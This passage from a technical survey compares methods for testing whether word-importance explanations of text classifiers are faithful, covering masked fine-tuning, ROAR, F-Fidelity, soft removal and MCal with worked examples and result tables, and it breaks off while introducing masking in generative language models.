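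Neither method reduces accuracy much on complete texts. With counterfactual training, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on the findings of medical trials, and accuracy on fact-checking did not fall. Madsen and colleagues found no loss on their 16 datasets, and a few results improved. Training only on masked texts reduced accuracy, and many of those runs failed to reach a good solution. Masked fine-tuning also failed in this way with the larger version of RoBERTa on two sets of artificial reading puzzles, in up to three runs out of five. It also needed about twice as many passes through the training data.

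### What the classifier should learn to output

Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label "positive" on a review after hiding all its words of praise. They argue that the classifier can detect from the masks that something is missing. Its best output is then a probability that reflects the visible words and allows for what the hidden ones might have been.

One can derive this from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which charges −log q when the classifier gives probability q to the correct label. Take all the training texts that look identical after masking, and let p be the share of them with the label "positive". If the classifier outputs q as the probability of "positive", its average loss on these texts is

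L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the output equals the share of positive labels among texts with the same visible words:

best output = P(label | visible words)

When every token is masked, all texts of the same length look alike. If length is unrelated to the label, the best output is the frequency of each class.

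An invented dataset of 100 two-word reviews illustrates the result. It contains 45 copies of "truly superb" (positive), 25 of "truly awful" (negative), 15 of "hardly superb" (negative) and 15 of "hardly awful" (positive).

| Masked review | Matching reviews | Best probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] superb | 45 positive, 15 negative | 0.75 |
| [MASK] awful | 15 positive, 25 negative | 0.38 |
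| truly [MASK] | 45 positive, 25 negative | 0.64 |
| hardly [MASK] | 15 positive, 15 negative | 0.50 |
| [MASK] [MASK] | 60 positive, 40 negative | 0.60 |

The best output for the complete review "truly superb" is 1, so leave-one-out gives "superb" an importance score of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and "truly" a score of 0.25. Anyone can trace both scores to the training data. After standard fine-tuning, by contrast, the outputs for the masked reviews could be almost anything. In the sentiment dictionary example, mask training should likewise lead both runs to output the share of positive words for a lone [MASK].

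The value 0.64 is also the average of the best outputs for "truly superb" (1) and "truly awful" (0), weighted by how common each review is. *Explaining by Removing* proves that the best output for an incomplete text is in general such an average, and that no other output is consistent with the laws of probability. A classifier trained well on masked inputs therefore computes this average in one pass, whereas averaging over likely words only approximates it and requires a language model and many passes.

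The derivation requires masks that do not depend on the text or its label. Suppose a selector hides the first word of each positive review and the second word of each negative one. "[MASK] superb" then comes only from positive reviews, so the best output for it is 1 instead of 0.75. The mask's position now encodes the label, like the comma in select-then-predict models.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. A selector kept a single pixel of each image, and a predictor trained with it recognised 96.0% of the digits. The selector had evidently classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. A network trained on random masks recognised only 11.4% of the digits from the same pixels, about the same as guessing. Both recipes for text hide words purely at random, so the classifier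 has no code to learn.

The derivation also suggests how mask training would affect the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of Wikipedia comments that Crothers and colleagues compared. About 91% of the comments are harmless, so after mask training both classifiers should give a fully masked comment a probability of about 0.91 of being harmless. Masking the words of a harmless comment should therefore not change either classifier's prediction. The gap between their fidelity scores should shrink, mainly because BERT's higher score would fall.

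### Checking that masked texts are familiar

Accuracy gives some evidence that the training works. After masked fine-tuning, RoBERTa's accuracy on fully masked texts matched that of always guessing the most common class. Hase and colleagues found that counterfactual training raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed tokens by up to 22.9 points compared with standard fine-tuning.

For partly masked texts, however, nobody knows how accurate an ideal classifier would be. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test called MaSF, which was new to text because its inventors had developed it for images. It compares the numbers inside the network with those that the network produces for familiar inputs:

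1. Mask the validation texts in the same way as the training texts and run the classifier on them. For each number in a layer's lists, record the largest value over all the tokens of a text.
2. Run the classifier on a test text and find out how extreme its values are. If only 2% of the validation texts had a smaller value, the p-value is 0.02, and unusually large values count in the same way.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer, then combine the layers, and compare each result with the validation texts again.
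4. Combine the results for all test texts into one p-value, and reject the whole set as out-of-distribution if it is below 0.05.

The combining steps are necessary because a network with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token produces 9,216 p-values for a single text, and hundreds of them would be small by chance. Within a layer, MaSF sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of

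pᵢ × N / i

a formula known as Simes's method. For the p-values 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.50, the products are 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.50, so the combined value is 0.04. Across layers, it adds up −2 log p, which is Fisher's method.

Madsen and colleagues masked words in each text in the order given by each importance measure and applied the test at every step. The masked texts passed consistently only when the classifier had been trained with masked fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning did less damage on a set of yes-or-no questions, perhaps because its 7,542 training examples were too few to completely erase what the network had learned about the mask symbol.

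MaSF assumes that a text is familiar and checks for evidence against this, so passing the test means only that it found too little evidence, not that the text is familiar. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to see more tests of this kind.

MaSF can also raise false alarms. On one set of reading puzzles, it rejected fully masked texts even though the classifier was as accurate on them as one could expect. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data. Their procedure fully masks a nine-token review with probability 1/10, but a 100-token text with probability only 1/101, so the problem should be worse for long texts.

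The comparison between the two kinds of classifier is not quite like with like either. If the validation texts always match the training texts, a classifier with standard fine-tuning has only complete texts as its reference. Compared with those, masked texts should look unusual in any network that registers missing words, even if its outputs are sensible. The result for masked fine-tuning is more informative because it suggests that the network does not process masks chosen by an explanation very differently from the random ones in its training.

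### Faithfulness scores after masked fine-tuning

Researchers can use such a classifier to test a ranking of words without retraining it. Madsen and colleagues otherwise followed their 2021 procedure, masking 10% of the tokens at a time and recomputing the importance scores after each step.

One of the rankings came from beam search. At each step, it tries every remaining token as the next to mask and keeps the ten partial masking orders that reduce the model's confidence most. This takes up to 10 × n² passes for n tokens, or 5,760 passes for a text of 24 tokens and 2.6 million for one of 512. On one set of reading puzzles, beam search took about 21 hours, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out and two minutes for gradients. Madsen and colleagues left it out on the four datasets with the longest texts.

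The table shows the results for SST-2. The area is the average distance, in percentage points, between the curve for random masking and the curve for the ranking. The relative area is the score from the 2021 experiments with retraining. An "unsigned" ranking uses only the size of each score.

| Importance measure | Area | Relative area | Relative area with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 12.2 | 40% | 26% |
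| Gradient times input, unsigned | 7.1 | 24% | 19% |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | −12% | |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 45% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 106% | |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 55% | |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171% | |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187% | |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods that mask words are consistently the most faithful, because they benefit from the new training. For signed scores, results on the other datasets support this conclusion. With the smaller version of RoBERTa, leave-one-out beat integrated gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets and practically tied on the remaining one.

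However, much of this lead depends on the sign. Unsigned leave-one-out did worse than the plain gradient norm on long film reviews (40% against 48%) and on hospital notes about anaemia (49% against 62%). Both datasets contain long texts that tend to be repetitive, and training on masked inputs does not solve the problem of repeated evidence.

Scores exceed 100% because signed rankings can cause the classifier to switch to the opposite class. On SST-2, accuracy under random masking averages about 81%, which is about 30 points above the accuracy for fully masked texts (roughly 51%). Signed leave-one-out is 51.6 points below the random curve, at about 30%. The switch can be reasonable given the words that remain, such as the complaint about the plot once "superb" is masked, but a score of 171% does not mean that a ranking is more than perfectly faithful.

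The test may be circular for beam search, which searches directly for an order that makes the classifier fail, because the test then measures how badly the classifier fails. A high score shows that the search works, but it isn't independent evidence that the order reflects the classifier's reasoning. Beam search also doesn't always find the order with the largest area. Leave-one-out had a larger area on three of the 12 datasets where both were available, including the yes-or-no questions, where it reached 323% and beam search reached 261%.

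Results in the last column of the table seem better with masked fine-tuning than with retraining, and some differences elsewhere are large. Integrated gradients scored −27.9% on one set of reading puzzles with retraining and 101% with masked fine-tuning, but 35% on long film reviews with both. Madsen and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect because the classifiers differ. Retraining also leaks the correct label, since a new classifier can learn from which words are missing, and this can make good rankings look bad. They suspect that gradient methods improve partly because masked fine-tuning avoids this leak. Some of the improvement may also come from training that makes the network less sensitive to missing information.

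### Why worse scores may be more honest

Hase and colleagues compared BERT classifiers trained with standard fine-tuning to ones trained with counterfactual training, and many scores were worse with counterfactual training. The table gives the results for highlights found by random search, in percentage points of confidence. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Task | Sufficiency: standard / counterfactual | Comprehensiveness: standard / counterfactual |
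|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −1.5 / 15.4 | 87.4 / 84.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | −0.6 / −2.5 | 55.8 / 31.6 |
| Findings of medical trials | −17.1 / −12.7 | 42.8 / 26.5 |
| Fact-checking | −1.5 / −1.2 | 32.5 / 18.8 |
| Reading comprehension | −7.4 / −6.0 | 35.3 / 22.2 |
| Sentences from film reviews | −0.9 / 2.7 | 56.1 / 49.0 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every task. Sufficiency changed little on most of them but became much worse on the sentence pairs.

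The sentence pairs give the clearest reason to treat the worse score as the more accurate one. An average pair has about 24 tokens, so the test keeps 2, 3, 5 or 12 of them. The standard classifier was slightly more confident with these fragments than with the complete pair. But two or three words rarely establish whether one sentence follows from another, so a classifier that outputs realistic probabilities should lose confidence, as the one with counterfactual training does. In a film review, a rise in confidence can be legitimate, because dropping "thin" removes evidence against the verdict.

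Hase and colleagues attribute the standard classifiers' better scores to extreme outputs on unfamiliar texts. They therefore think it would be a mistake to prefer standard classifiers for seeming easier to explain.

The results for integrated gradients fit this account. The method does not search for fragments with extreme outputs, so its scores should suffer less when the outputs become more sensible. Its sufficiency improved on all five tasks for which Hase and colleagues report it, for example from 43.8 to 32.9 on the sentence pairs and from 20.8 to 9.1 on the yes-or-no questions. Counterfactual training therefore also seems to help classifiers use the words that remain.

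The change in scores still cannot show which classifier has the more faithful highlights. If counterfactual training leads a classifier to use more of the evidence, its comprehensiveness might be lower than the standard classifier's because it is more robust, not because its highlights are less faithful.

### Does mask training make highlights faithful?

Random masks differ from masks based on an explanation. Suppose a review contains ten words of praise and ten words of complaint. If the masking rate is random, the chance that a mask hides all the praise and keeps all the complaints is about one in four million. Masking by a signed ranking produces this pattern by design. A classifier trained on random masks therefore has to generalise to explanation-based ones, and the MaSF result is the only direct evidence that it does.

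The training could use masks from real explanations, but Hase and colleagues estimate that this would require up to 1,000 times as many forward passes. They tried a version that needed less computation, using real explanations only in the last pass through the data. The explanations kept changing as the classifier changed, and the final scores were sometimes close to those of standard classifiers, so the training may have done little to make the classifier robust. Explanation masks would also violate the independence assumption in the derivation of the ideal output. If the masks depend on the label, the classifier can learn the label from them.

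Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes importance measures more faithful, but they did not score the same measures on classifiers with standard fine-tuning. They reason that the test would be invalid for those classifiers because the masked texts would be out-of-distribution. Their reasoning is consistent, but it leaves the claim without a direct comparison. Support for the claim comes from the theoretical argument, the strong results of methods that mask words, and the imperfect comparison with retraining.

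A more basic problem is that the scores may not describe how the classifier handles complete reviews. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and the rating "9/10", and no negative review contains either. A classifier might use only the rating on complete reviews, and use "superb" only when a mask hides the rating. A highlight on "superb" would then have a sufficiency of zero, which counts as excellent, because the classifier is just as confident with that word alone, even though the word played no part in its decision on the complete review. Mask training makes such a backup more likely because it rewards the classifier for using whatever evidence remains.

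More generally, the derivation implies that if two classifiers both reach the ideal output for every masked text, they give every word the same leave-one-out score and every highlight the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness, even if they compute these outputs in entirely different ways. As training gets closer to this ideal, the scores increasingly reflect how words relate to labels in the data and become less useful for distinguishing one classifier from another.

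This is partly an advantage for Hase and colleagues, who want highlights not to depend on a random starting point, although they do not promise that their training removes that dependence entirely. If a developer suspects that a classifier has learned an unintended shortcut, the shortcut should show up in the scores, even for an ideal classifier, as long as it really predicts the label in the training data. But when the classifier relies on a word for no good reason, the scores will show this only to the extent that its outputs on masked texts are wrong in the same way.

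The method also has to be chosen before the classifier is trained, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wants to use it to explain a classifier already in use has to train a new one.

Researchers could use the planted shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues to make the missing comparison. They could train one classifier with standard fine-tuning and another with masked fine-tuning on the same planted data, then count how often leave-one-out or LIME ranks the planted tokens first. If unfamiliar masks explain why LIME usually did worse with [MASK] than with the unknown-word symbol, masked fine-tuning should close that gap.

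## Tests that use a second model or correct the output

It is too late to use masked fine-tuning on the many classifiers already in use. To test highlights for one of these, researchers can train a second classifier that handles missing words, hide words less abruptly, or correct the original classifier's outputs.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues named their test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They designed it for images, and it works as follows:

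1. Train a classifier and compute importance scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring 10% of the pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

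If a ranking is good, the new classifier should lose more accuracy than it does when random pixels are removed. If it doesn't, either the ranking is poor or the remaining pixels repeat the information in the removed ones.

Gradients and integrated gradients seemed to work without retraining. With retraining, they did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three image collections, and no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the classifier. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute scores on 15 noisy copies of an image, then one takes the variance of the scores and the other averages their squares.

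Madsen and colleagues adapted the test to text in 2021. They replace words with [MASK] instead of deleting them, so the length stays the same. To deal with repeated evidence, their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the importance scores after each round of retraining and then masks the next 10% of tokens. On hospital notes about diabetes, which average 2,207 tokens, gradient rankings beat random masking only when the scores were recomputed.

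The next table gives the relative area between curves, in percent, for recurrent networks with attention, the type of network in Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter. A score of zero is no better than random.

| Importance measure | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs | Diabetes notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 66.5 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
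| Gradient times input | 28.0 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 33.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 11.4 |

Attention ranks first on two of these datasets and scores well above zero on all four, so the words it marks tend to carry information that a retrained network cannot easily replace. No measure is best on every dataset. Integrated gradients need about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile.

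### Costs, leaks and blurred masks

Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered image datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. For text, ten masking levels and five random starts require 50 new classifiers for each combination of importance measure and dataset. Madsen and colleagues found this feasible with RoBERTa, but not with much larger models or with slow explanation methods such as SHAP.

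The pattern of removals can also leak the label. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose 30 of 50 positive reviews and 20 of 50 negative ones contain it. A classifier with no other evidence can reach at most 60% accuracy. An importance measure may mark "and" as evidence for the positive label but not for the negative one, so the test masks it only in the positive reviews. Any review that still shows "and" must then be negative. The new classifier gets those 20 reviews right and calls the rest positive, so masking a useful word raises its accuracy to 70%.

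The leak arises because the test computes importance scores for the correct label, even where the classifier predicted another one. Madsen and colleagues chose the correct label because masking the words that caused a wrong prediction could raise accuracy, and the test would then partly measure how often the classifier is wrong. In their results, the leak showed up mainly on artificial reading puzzles, where accuracy sometimes rose as they masked more words.

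They argue that a leak can only make a measure look less faithful than it is. This holds for a comparison with random masking, which leaks nothing. But a comparison between two measures can still give the wrong result, because the better one may leak more. In a test that keeps the top-ranked words and removes the rest, a leak would make the measure look more faithful than it is. Hooker and colleagues tried such a test on images and found that it barely distinguished between the methods.

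Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different weakness. They processed finished importance maps without consulting the classifier or the data. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the classifier:

I(classifier; processed map) ≤ I(classifier; original map)

ROAR scores still often improved. Song and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards blurry masks, which they found on three image datasets. Hooker and colleagues' results may include an example. Squaring the basic methods' scores moved them from worse than random to slightly better than random, although squaring only discards the sign. The two most successful methods also tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, whose colours a new network can probably infer from their neighbours. Text has no exact equivalent of blur,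 but a measure that masks whole phrases may gain a similar advantage over one that masks scattered words.

### Judging a different classifier

ROAR measures the accuracy of new classifiers trained on masked text, rather than the classifier being explained. In the earlier example, the classifier treats "the plot is" as a sign that a review comes from a website full of praise. If the test masks that phrase everywhere, a new classifier learns from words like "superb" instead, and its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct highlight gets a poor score.

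Recomputing the scores would mask "superb" in the next round, and accuracy would then drop. But "superb" explains the second classifier's decisions, not the first one's. After the first round, Recursive ROAR tests explanations of a series of new classifiers, each trained on the text that remained after the previous round of masking.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable when the original uses most of the available evidence, but it fails for a classifier that relies on odd cues, the kind a developer most needs to catch. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. Madsen and colleagues similarly say that their test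 evaluates a type of model on a task rather than a particular trained copy.

### Fine-tuning one copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the second classifier closer to the first by fine-tuning a copy of the trained classifier on inputs with a random share of elements removed, up to a limit β. Because the removals do not depend on any explanation, they do not leak information about the label, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

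The test then removes only a random part of the highlight. Let g be the fine-tuned copy, y the correct label, n the number of tokens in the text and s the number in the highlight. The score is the average over all texts of

FFid⁺ = 1[g(x) = y] − P(g(x without a random share α⁺ of the highlight) = y)

where 1[…] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. FFid⁻ is the same with a random share α⁻ of the tokens outside the highlight. A good highlight has a high FFid⁺ and a low FFid⁻. The shares are

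α⁺ = min(α, βn / s)

α⁻ = min(α, βn / (n − s))

so the test never removes a larger part of the text than the copy met in fine-tuning. By default, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, and Zheng and colleagues average over 50 random draws.

In a review of 100 tokens, the cap is ten tokens. With a ten-token highlight, FFid⁺ removes five of the ten highlighted tokens and FFid⁻ removes ten of the other 90, whereas ordinary sufficiency would remove all 90. F-Fidelity therefore tests only whether the prediction holds when a few words outside the highlight are removed, not whether a short highlight is enough on its own.

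Partial removal also brings back the problem of repetition. "The movie is great. I really liked it." has ten tokens, counting full stops, so the cap is one token. If the highlight is "great, liked", the test removes only one of the two words at a time, and the other keeps the prediction positive. FFid⁺ is therefore zero, although the decision depends on the pair. In the nine-token review about the thin plot, the cap is 0.9 tokens, which the formula rounds down to zero for removals from the highlight, so the test removes none of the highlighted words.

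Because of the cap, FFid⁺ can also suggest how long a highlight should be. Suppose 20 of the 100 tokens matter equally, the other 80 hardly matter, and the explanation ranks the 20 first. As the highlight grows to 20 tokens, the test removes a growing number of important tokens, up to ten. Beyond that length it still removes ten, but some of them are unimportant. With a highlight of 40 tokens, only five of the ten removed tokens matter on average. The score should therefore peak at the right length. Zheng and colleagues proved a general version of this for inputs whose elements fall into clear tiers of importance, and confirmed it on pictures of digits. Words in a real review probably don't form such tiers, and the curve alone doesn't show whether the ranking was correct.

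### Explanations made worse on purpose

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct ranking they knew. They took the scores of an established method, such as integrated gradients, and mixed in random noise at levels from 0 to 100%. The explanation with the least noise should rank first and the pure noise last. They checked how well each test recovered this ranking at highlight lengths from 5% to 95%.

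The table gives the average rank correlations across these lengths, with signs adjusted so that 1 always means the correct order and −1 the reverse. The first figure in each cell is for removing highlighted parts, and the second is for removing the rest. "Plain removal" and "partial removal" both use the original classifier, but plain removal removes everything at once, while partial removal removes a random part.

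| Classifier and data | Plain removal | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, film-review sentences | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Transformer, film-review sentences | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Transformer, yes-or-no questions | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Convolutional network, small photographs | −0.57 / 0.99 | −0.09 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 1.00 |

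(A transformer is the type of network BERT is.) On the photographs, plain removal tended to rank the noisier explanations first, and ROAR did even worse, at −0.76. On text, plain removal worked almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how robust the networks are to missing input. Hiding 10% of the input reduced the image network's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, but the recurrent text network's only from 82.5% to 79.8%. They therefore recommend simpler tests for text classifiers that stay accurate when words are missing.

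This is the best evidence so far that unfamiliar inputs may do less harm in text than critics fear, but the test is easy. Telling a real explanation from one full of noise takes less precision than choosing between integrated gradients and LIME. When every test scores close to 1, the experiment cannot show which test is better. The classifiers were small, with one to four layers, and reached about 81% to 82% accuracy on the film-review sentences, so the result may not extend to BERT. The known order also holds only if the original explanation is better than noise. Recursive ROAR gave integrated gradients a negative score on sentence pairs, where adding noise might have improved the ranking.

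EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, also relies on random removals. It trains one network to predict labels from randomly masked inputs, then gives that network the highlights. Jethani and colleagues used this test in their experiment with single pixels of handwritten digits. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls EVAL-X a variation of ROAR. Unlike ROAR, EVAL-X needs only one extra network, and explanations cannot leak the label during training. But the network learns from the data rather than from the classifier, so EVAL-X measures how much evidence a highlight contains. F-Fidelity at least starts from the classifier's own parameters.

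### Hiding part of a word's embedding

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) keeps the original classifier and changes how words are removed. Ordinary sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat a word as either present or absent, so two methods that rank "like" and "movie" at the top get the same score, even if one gives nearly all the importance to "like" and the other to "movie".

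In soft removal, each token loses a random part of its embedding. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and aᵢ its importance score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and each entry of eᵢ is one with probability q and zero otherwise. For soft sufficiency, q = aᵢ, so important words keep most of their numbers. For soft comprehensiveness, q = 1 − aᵢ, so important words lose most of them. With a score of 0.75, "superb" would keep about 576 of BERT's 768 numbers in the first case and 192 in the second. The scores then use the same normalisation that Carton, Rathore and Tan introduced, with an all-zero input as the reference. No one has to choose a highlight length.

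Zhao and Aletras compared the measures by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a real explanation scores better on a measure than a random one for the same text. They used four tasks, five explanation methods, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Measure | Ordinary removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft removal is clearly better in this comparison, but chance would score 0.5, so soft comprehensiveness barely beats chance and soft sufficiency falls below it. Ties may account for some of the low figures. Both measures count a rise in confidence as zero loss, so a real and a random highlight can easily get the same score, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. Soft removal uses the full list of scores and probably produces fewer ties, which would raise its diagnosticity even if it did not measure faithfulness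 any better.

Partly erased embeddings may also be unfamiliar to the model. Zhao and Aletras describe their method as a special case of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values in a network to zero. BERT is trained with dropout, but at a rate of only 10% and without targeting important words.

The scale of the scores also affects the results. If an explanation gives every token a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test erases all of it, so the explanation gets perfect marks on both even though it explains nothing. Soft removal therefore needs a rule that puts different methods' scores on a common scale, much as ordinary removal needs a fixed highlight length.

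### Correcting the output

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how blacking out pixels distorts image classifiers' predictions. Sridhar and colleagues measure this missingness bias with the formula given earlier, which compares how often the classifier predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier untouched and adds a small correction after it. If z is the list of raw scores for a masked input, the corrected scores are

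R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table with one row and one column per class, and b adds a constant to each class. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit. Training runs the classifier on pairs of complete and masked inputs, and adjusts W and b so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the class that the classifier chose for the complete one. The target is the classifier's own decision, whether or not it was correct. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the distortion grows as more of the input disappears.

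The training loss is convex in W and b, because the corrected scores are linear in W and b and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The correction adds no dependence on a random start, although the classifier's outputs on masked text still depend on the random start of its own training.

The guarantee covers only the training loss, which Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge is not the same quantity as missingness bias. There may also be no best solution. For complete texts, multiplying all raw scores by a larger number always brings the output closer to the chosen class, so the loss keeps falling and the confidence keeps rising towards 1 for as long as training continues.

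The two text datasets in the experiments consist of multiple-choice medical questions. The model was Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, and a meaningless string replaced each hidden word. The table gives the missingness bias, averaged over masking rates for MCal.

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting words instead of replacing them | 0.150 | 0.259 |
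| Fine-tuning on masked questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocked attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

If four answers were equally common on complete questions, a bias of 0.161 would mean that one of them rose from 25% of predictions to just over half after masking. A bias of 0.0009 would mean a rise to about 27%.

MCal's advantage over fine-tuning may partly reflect how the two were set up. The fine-tuning masked each word with a probability of one half, so the model was rarely trained on lightly or heavily masked questions, while MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate. With one correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining. Sridhar and colleagues did not compare MCal with fine-tuning at varied masking rates, the method Madsen and colleagues use.

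### Do the right class frequencies give the right explanations?

A program that ignored the masked text and picked answers at random, with the right frequencies, would have no missingness bias, but importance scores computed from it would be noise. Explanations can therefore be useless even when the bias is low, so supporting MCal requires evidence about individual texts.

After MCal's correction, accuracy on masked inputs stayed the same or improved, which would not happen if the corrected answers were random. On brain scans, highlights from LIME and SHAP also had better sufficiency. But MCal is trained to reproduce the decision on the complete input from masked inputs, which is almost the same as training it for better sufficiency. For text, Sridhar and colleagues give one example, a medical question in which the correction raised the importance score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine),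 a typical sign of the drug side effect it concerned, and lowered that of a word for a part of the body. This makes the highlight more plausible, but they say that experts would have to confirm the improvement and that faithfulness needs further tests.

A two-class example shows most simply what a linear correction can repair. In this example, the classifier outputs a single raw score for "positive", and the correction lowers that score by 1 for every text with one masked word. The next table shows the result for the film review, where the confidence on the complete text stays at 0.92.

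| Word masked | "Positive" before correction | Importance | "Positive" after correction | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| but | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| plot | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

All the scores change, and "plot" now seems to matter, but the order is the same. Any correction that multiplies the raw score by a positive number and adds a constant keeps the order. Leave-one-out masks one word in each copy, so every copy gets the same correction and the highlight stays the same. The order can change with more than two classes, or with methods such as LIME that compare copies with different numbers of hidden words.

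If the bias is as superficial as Sridhar and colleagues think, much of the problem with masking is in the size of importance scores, and leave-one-out highlights from two-class classifiers already rank words in the right order. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would be affected more, because they depend on how much the output changes. The two classifiers trained on a dictionary of single words gave different explanations only because their outputs for a lone [MASK] differed. MCal would move both outputs to the share of words that the classifier labels positive, so the two runs would give the same explanations.

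If the distortion instead varies from one masked text to another, MCal cannot remove it, because the correction uses only the raw scores. Two masked reviews with the same raw scores get the same corrected output, even if one review's scores reflect its remaining words and the other's reflect an accident of training. Matching the class frequencies would not reveal this. Sridhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

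### Which classifier does the score describe?

A developer who tests highlights on an adapted copy needs some assurance that the copy makes its predictions for the same reasons as the classifier in use, and can start by comparing their predictions on complete inputs. On photographs, Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning with more removals made a copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. Even with their default limit, one image network's accuracy on complete pictures fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, so the copy and the original must have disagreed on at least 3% of them. The text classifiers' accuracy barely changed, but equally accurate classifiers can still make different mistakes.

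Even if the fine-tuned copy and the original classifier made identical predictions on complete texts, a test on the copy could misjudge a highlight. The earlier classifier uses only the rating "9/10", although "superb" occurs in the same reviews. A copy fine-tuned on texts with words removed at random learns to use "superb" when the rating is missing. It therefore still predicts "positive" when the test removes the rating, and the highlight "9/10" gets a score near zero even though it correctly shows what the original classifier uses.

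MCal comes closest to correcting for the effect of the mask symbol while keeping the classifier fixed, as Hase and colleagues want. It changes none of the classifier's parameters, and the developer can leave predictions on complete texts uncorrected. But it can repair only distortions visible in the raw scores.

Developers can avoid the question by deploying the adapted copy, as Madsen and colleagues propose with masked fine-tuning. This does not help a person who wants to dispute a decision that an older classifier has already made, because a highlight that explains the replacement could mark words that did not affect that decision.

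## Masking words in generative language models

Much text classification now relies on models trained to predict the next word rather than to fill gaps. To classify the film review with such a model, one puts it in a prompt such as "Classify the sentiment. Text: the plot is thin but the acting is superb. Sentiment:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these are 0.46 and 0.04, the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.04) = 0.92.

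Ordinary next-word training contains no blanks, so a mask symbol has no trained meaning for generative language models. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues for [MASK] as a baseline, but its argument depends on pretraining with masks and so does not apply to these models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* nevertheless claims that [MASK] creates no out-of-distribution input, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim in almost the same words. Measurements on at least one model contradict this claim.

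### How unlikely a masked text is

The measurements come from *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, by Sepehr Kamahi and Yadollah Yaghoobzadeh. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned one on each classification task. The other was already instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests in general, and they did not train it further.

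A next-word model assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as its own detector of unusual inputs. The measure is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL(x) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

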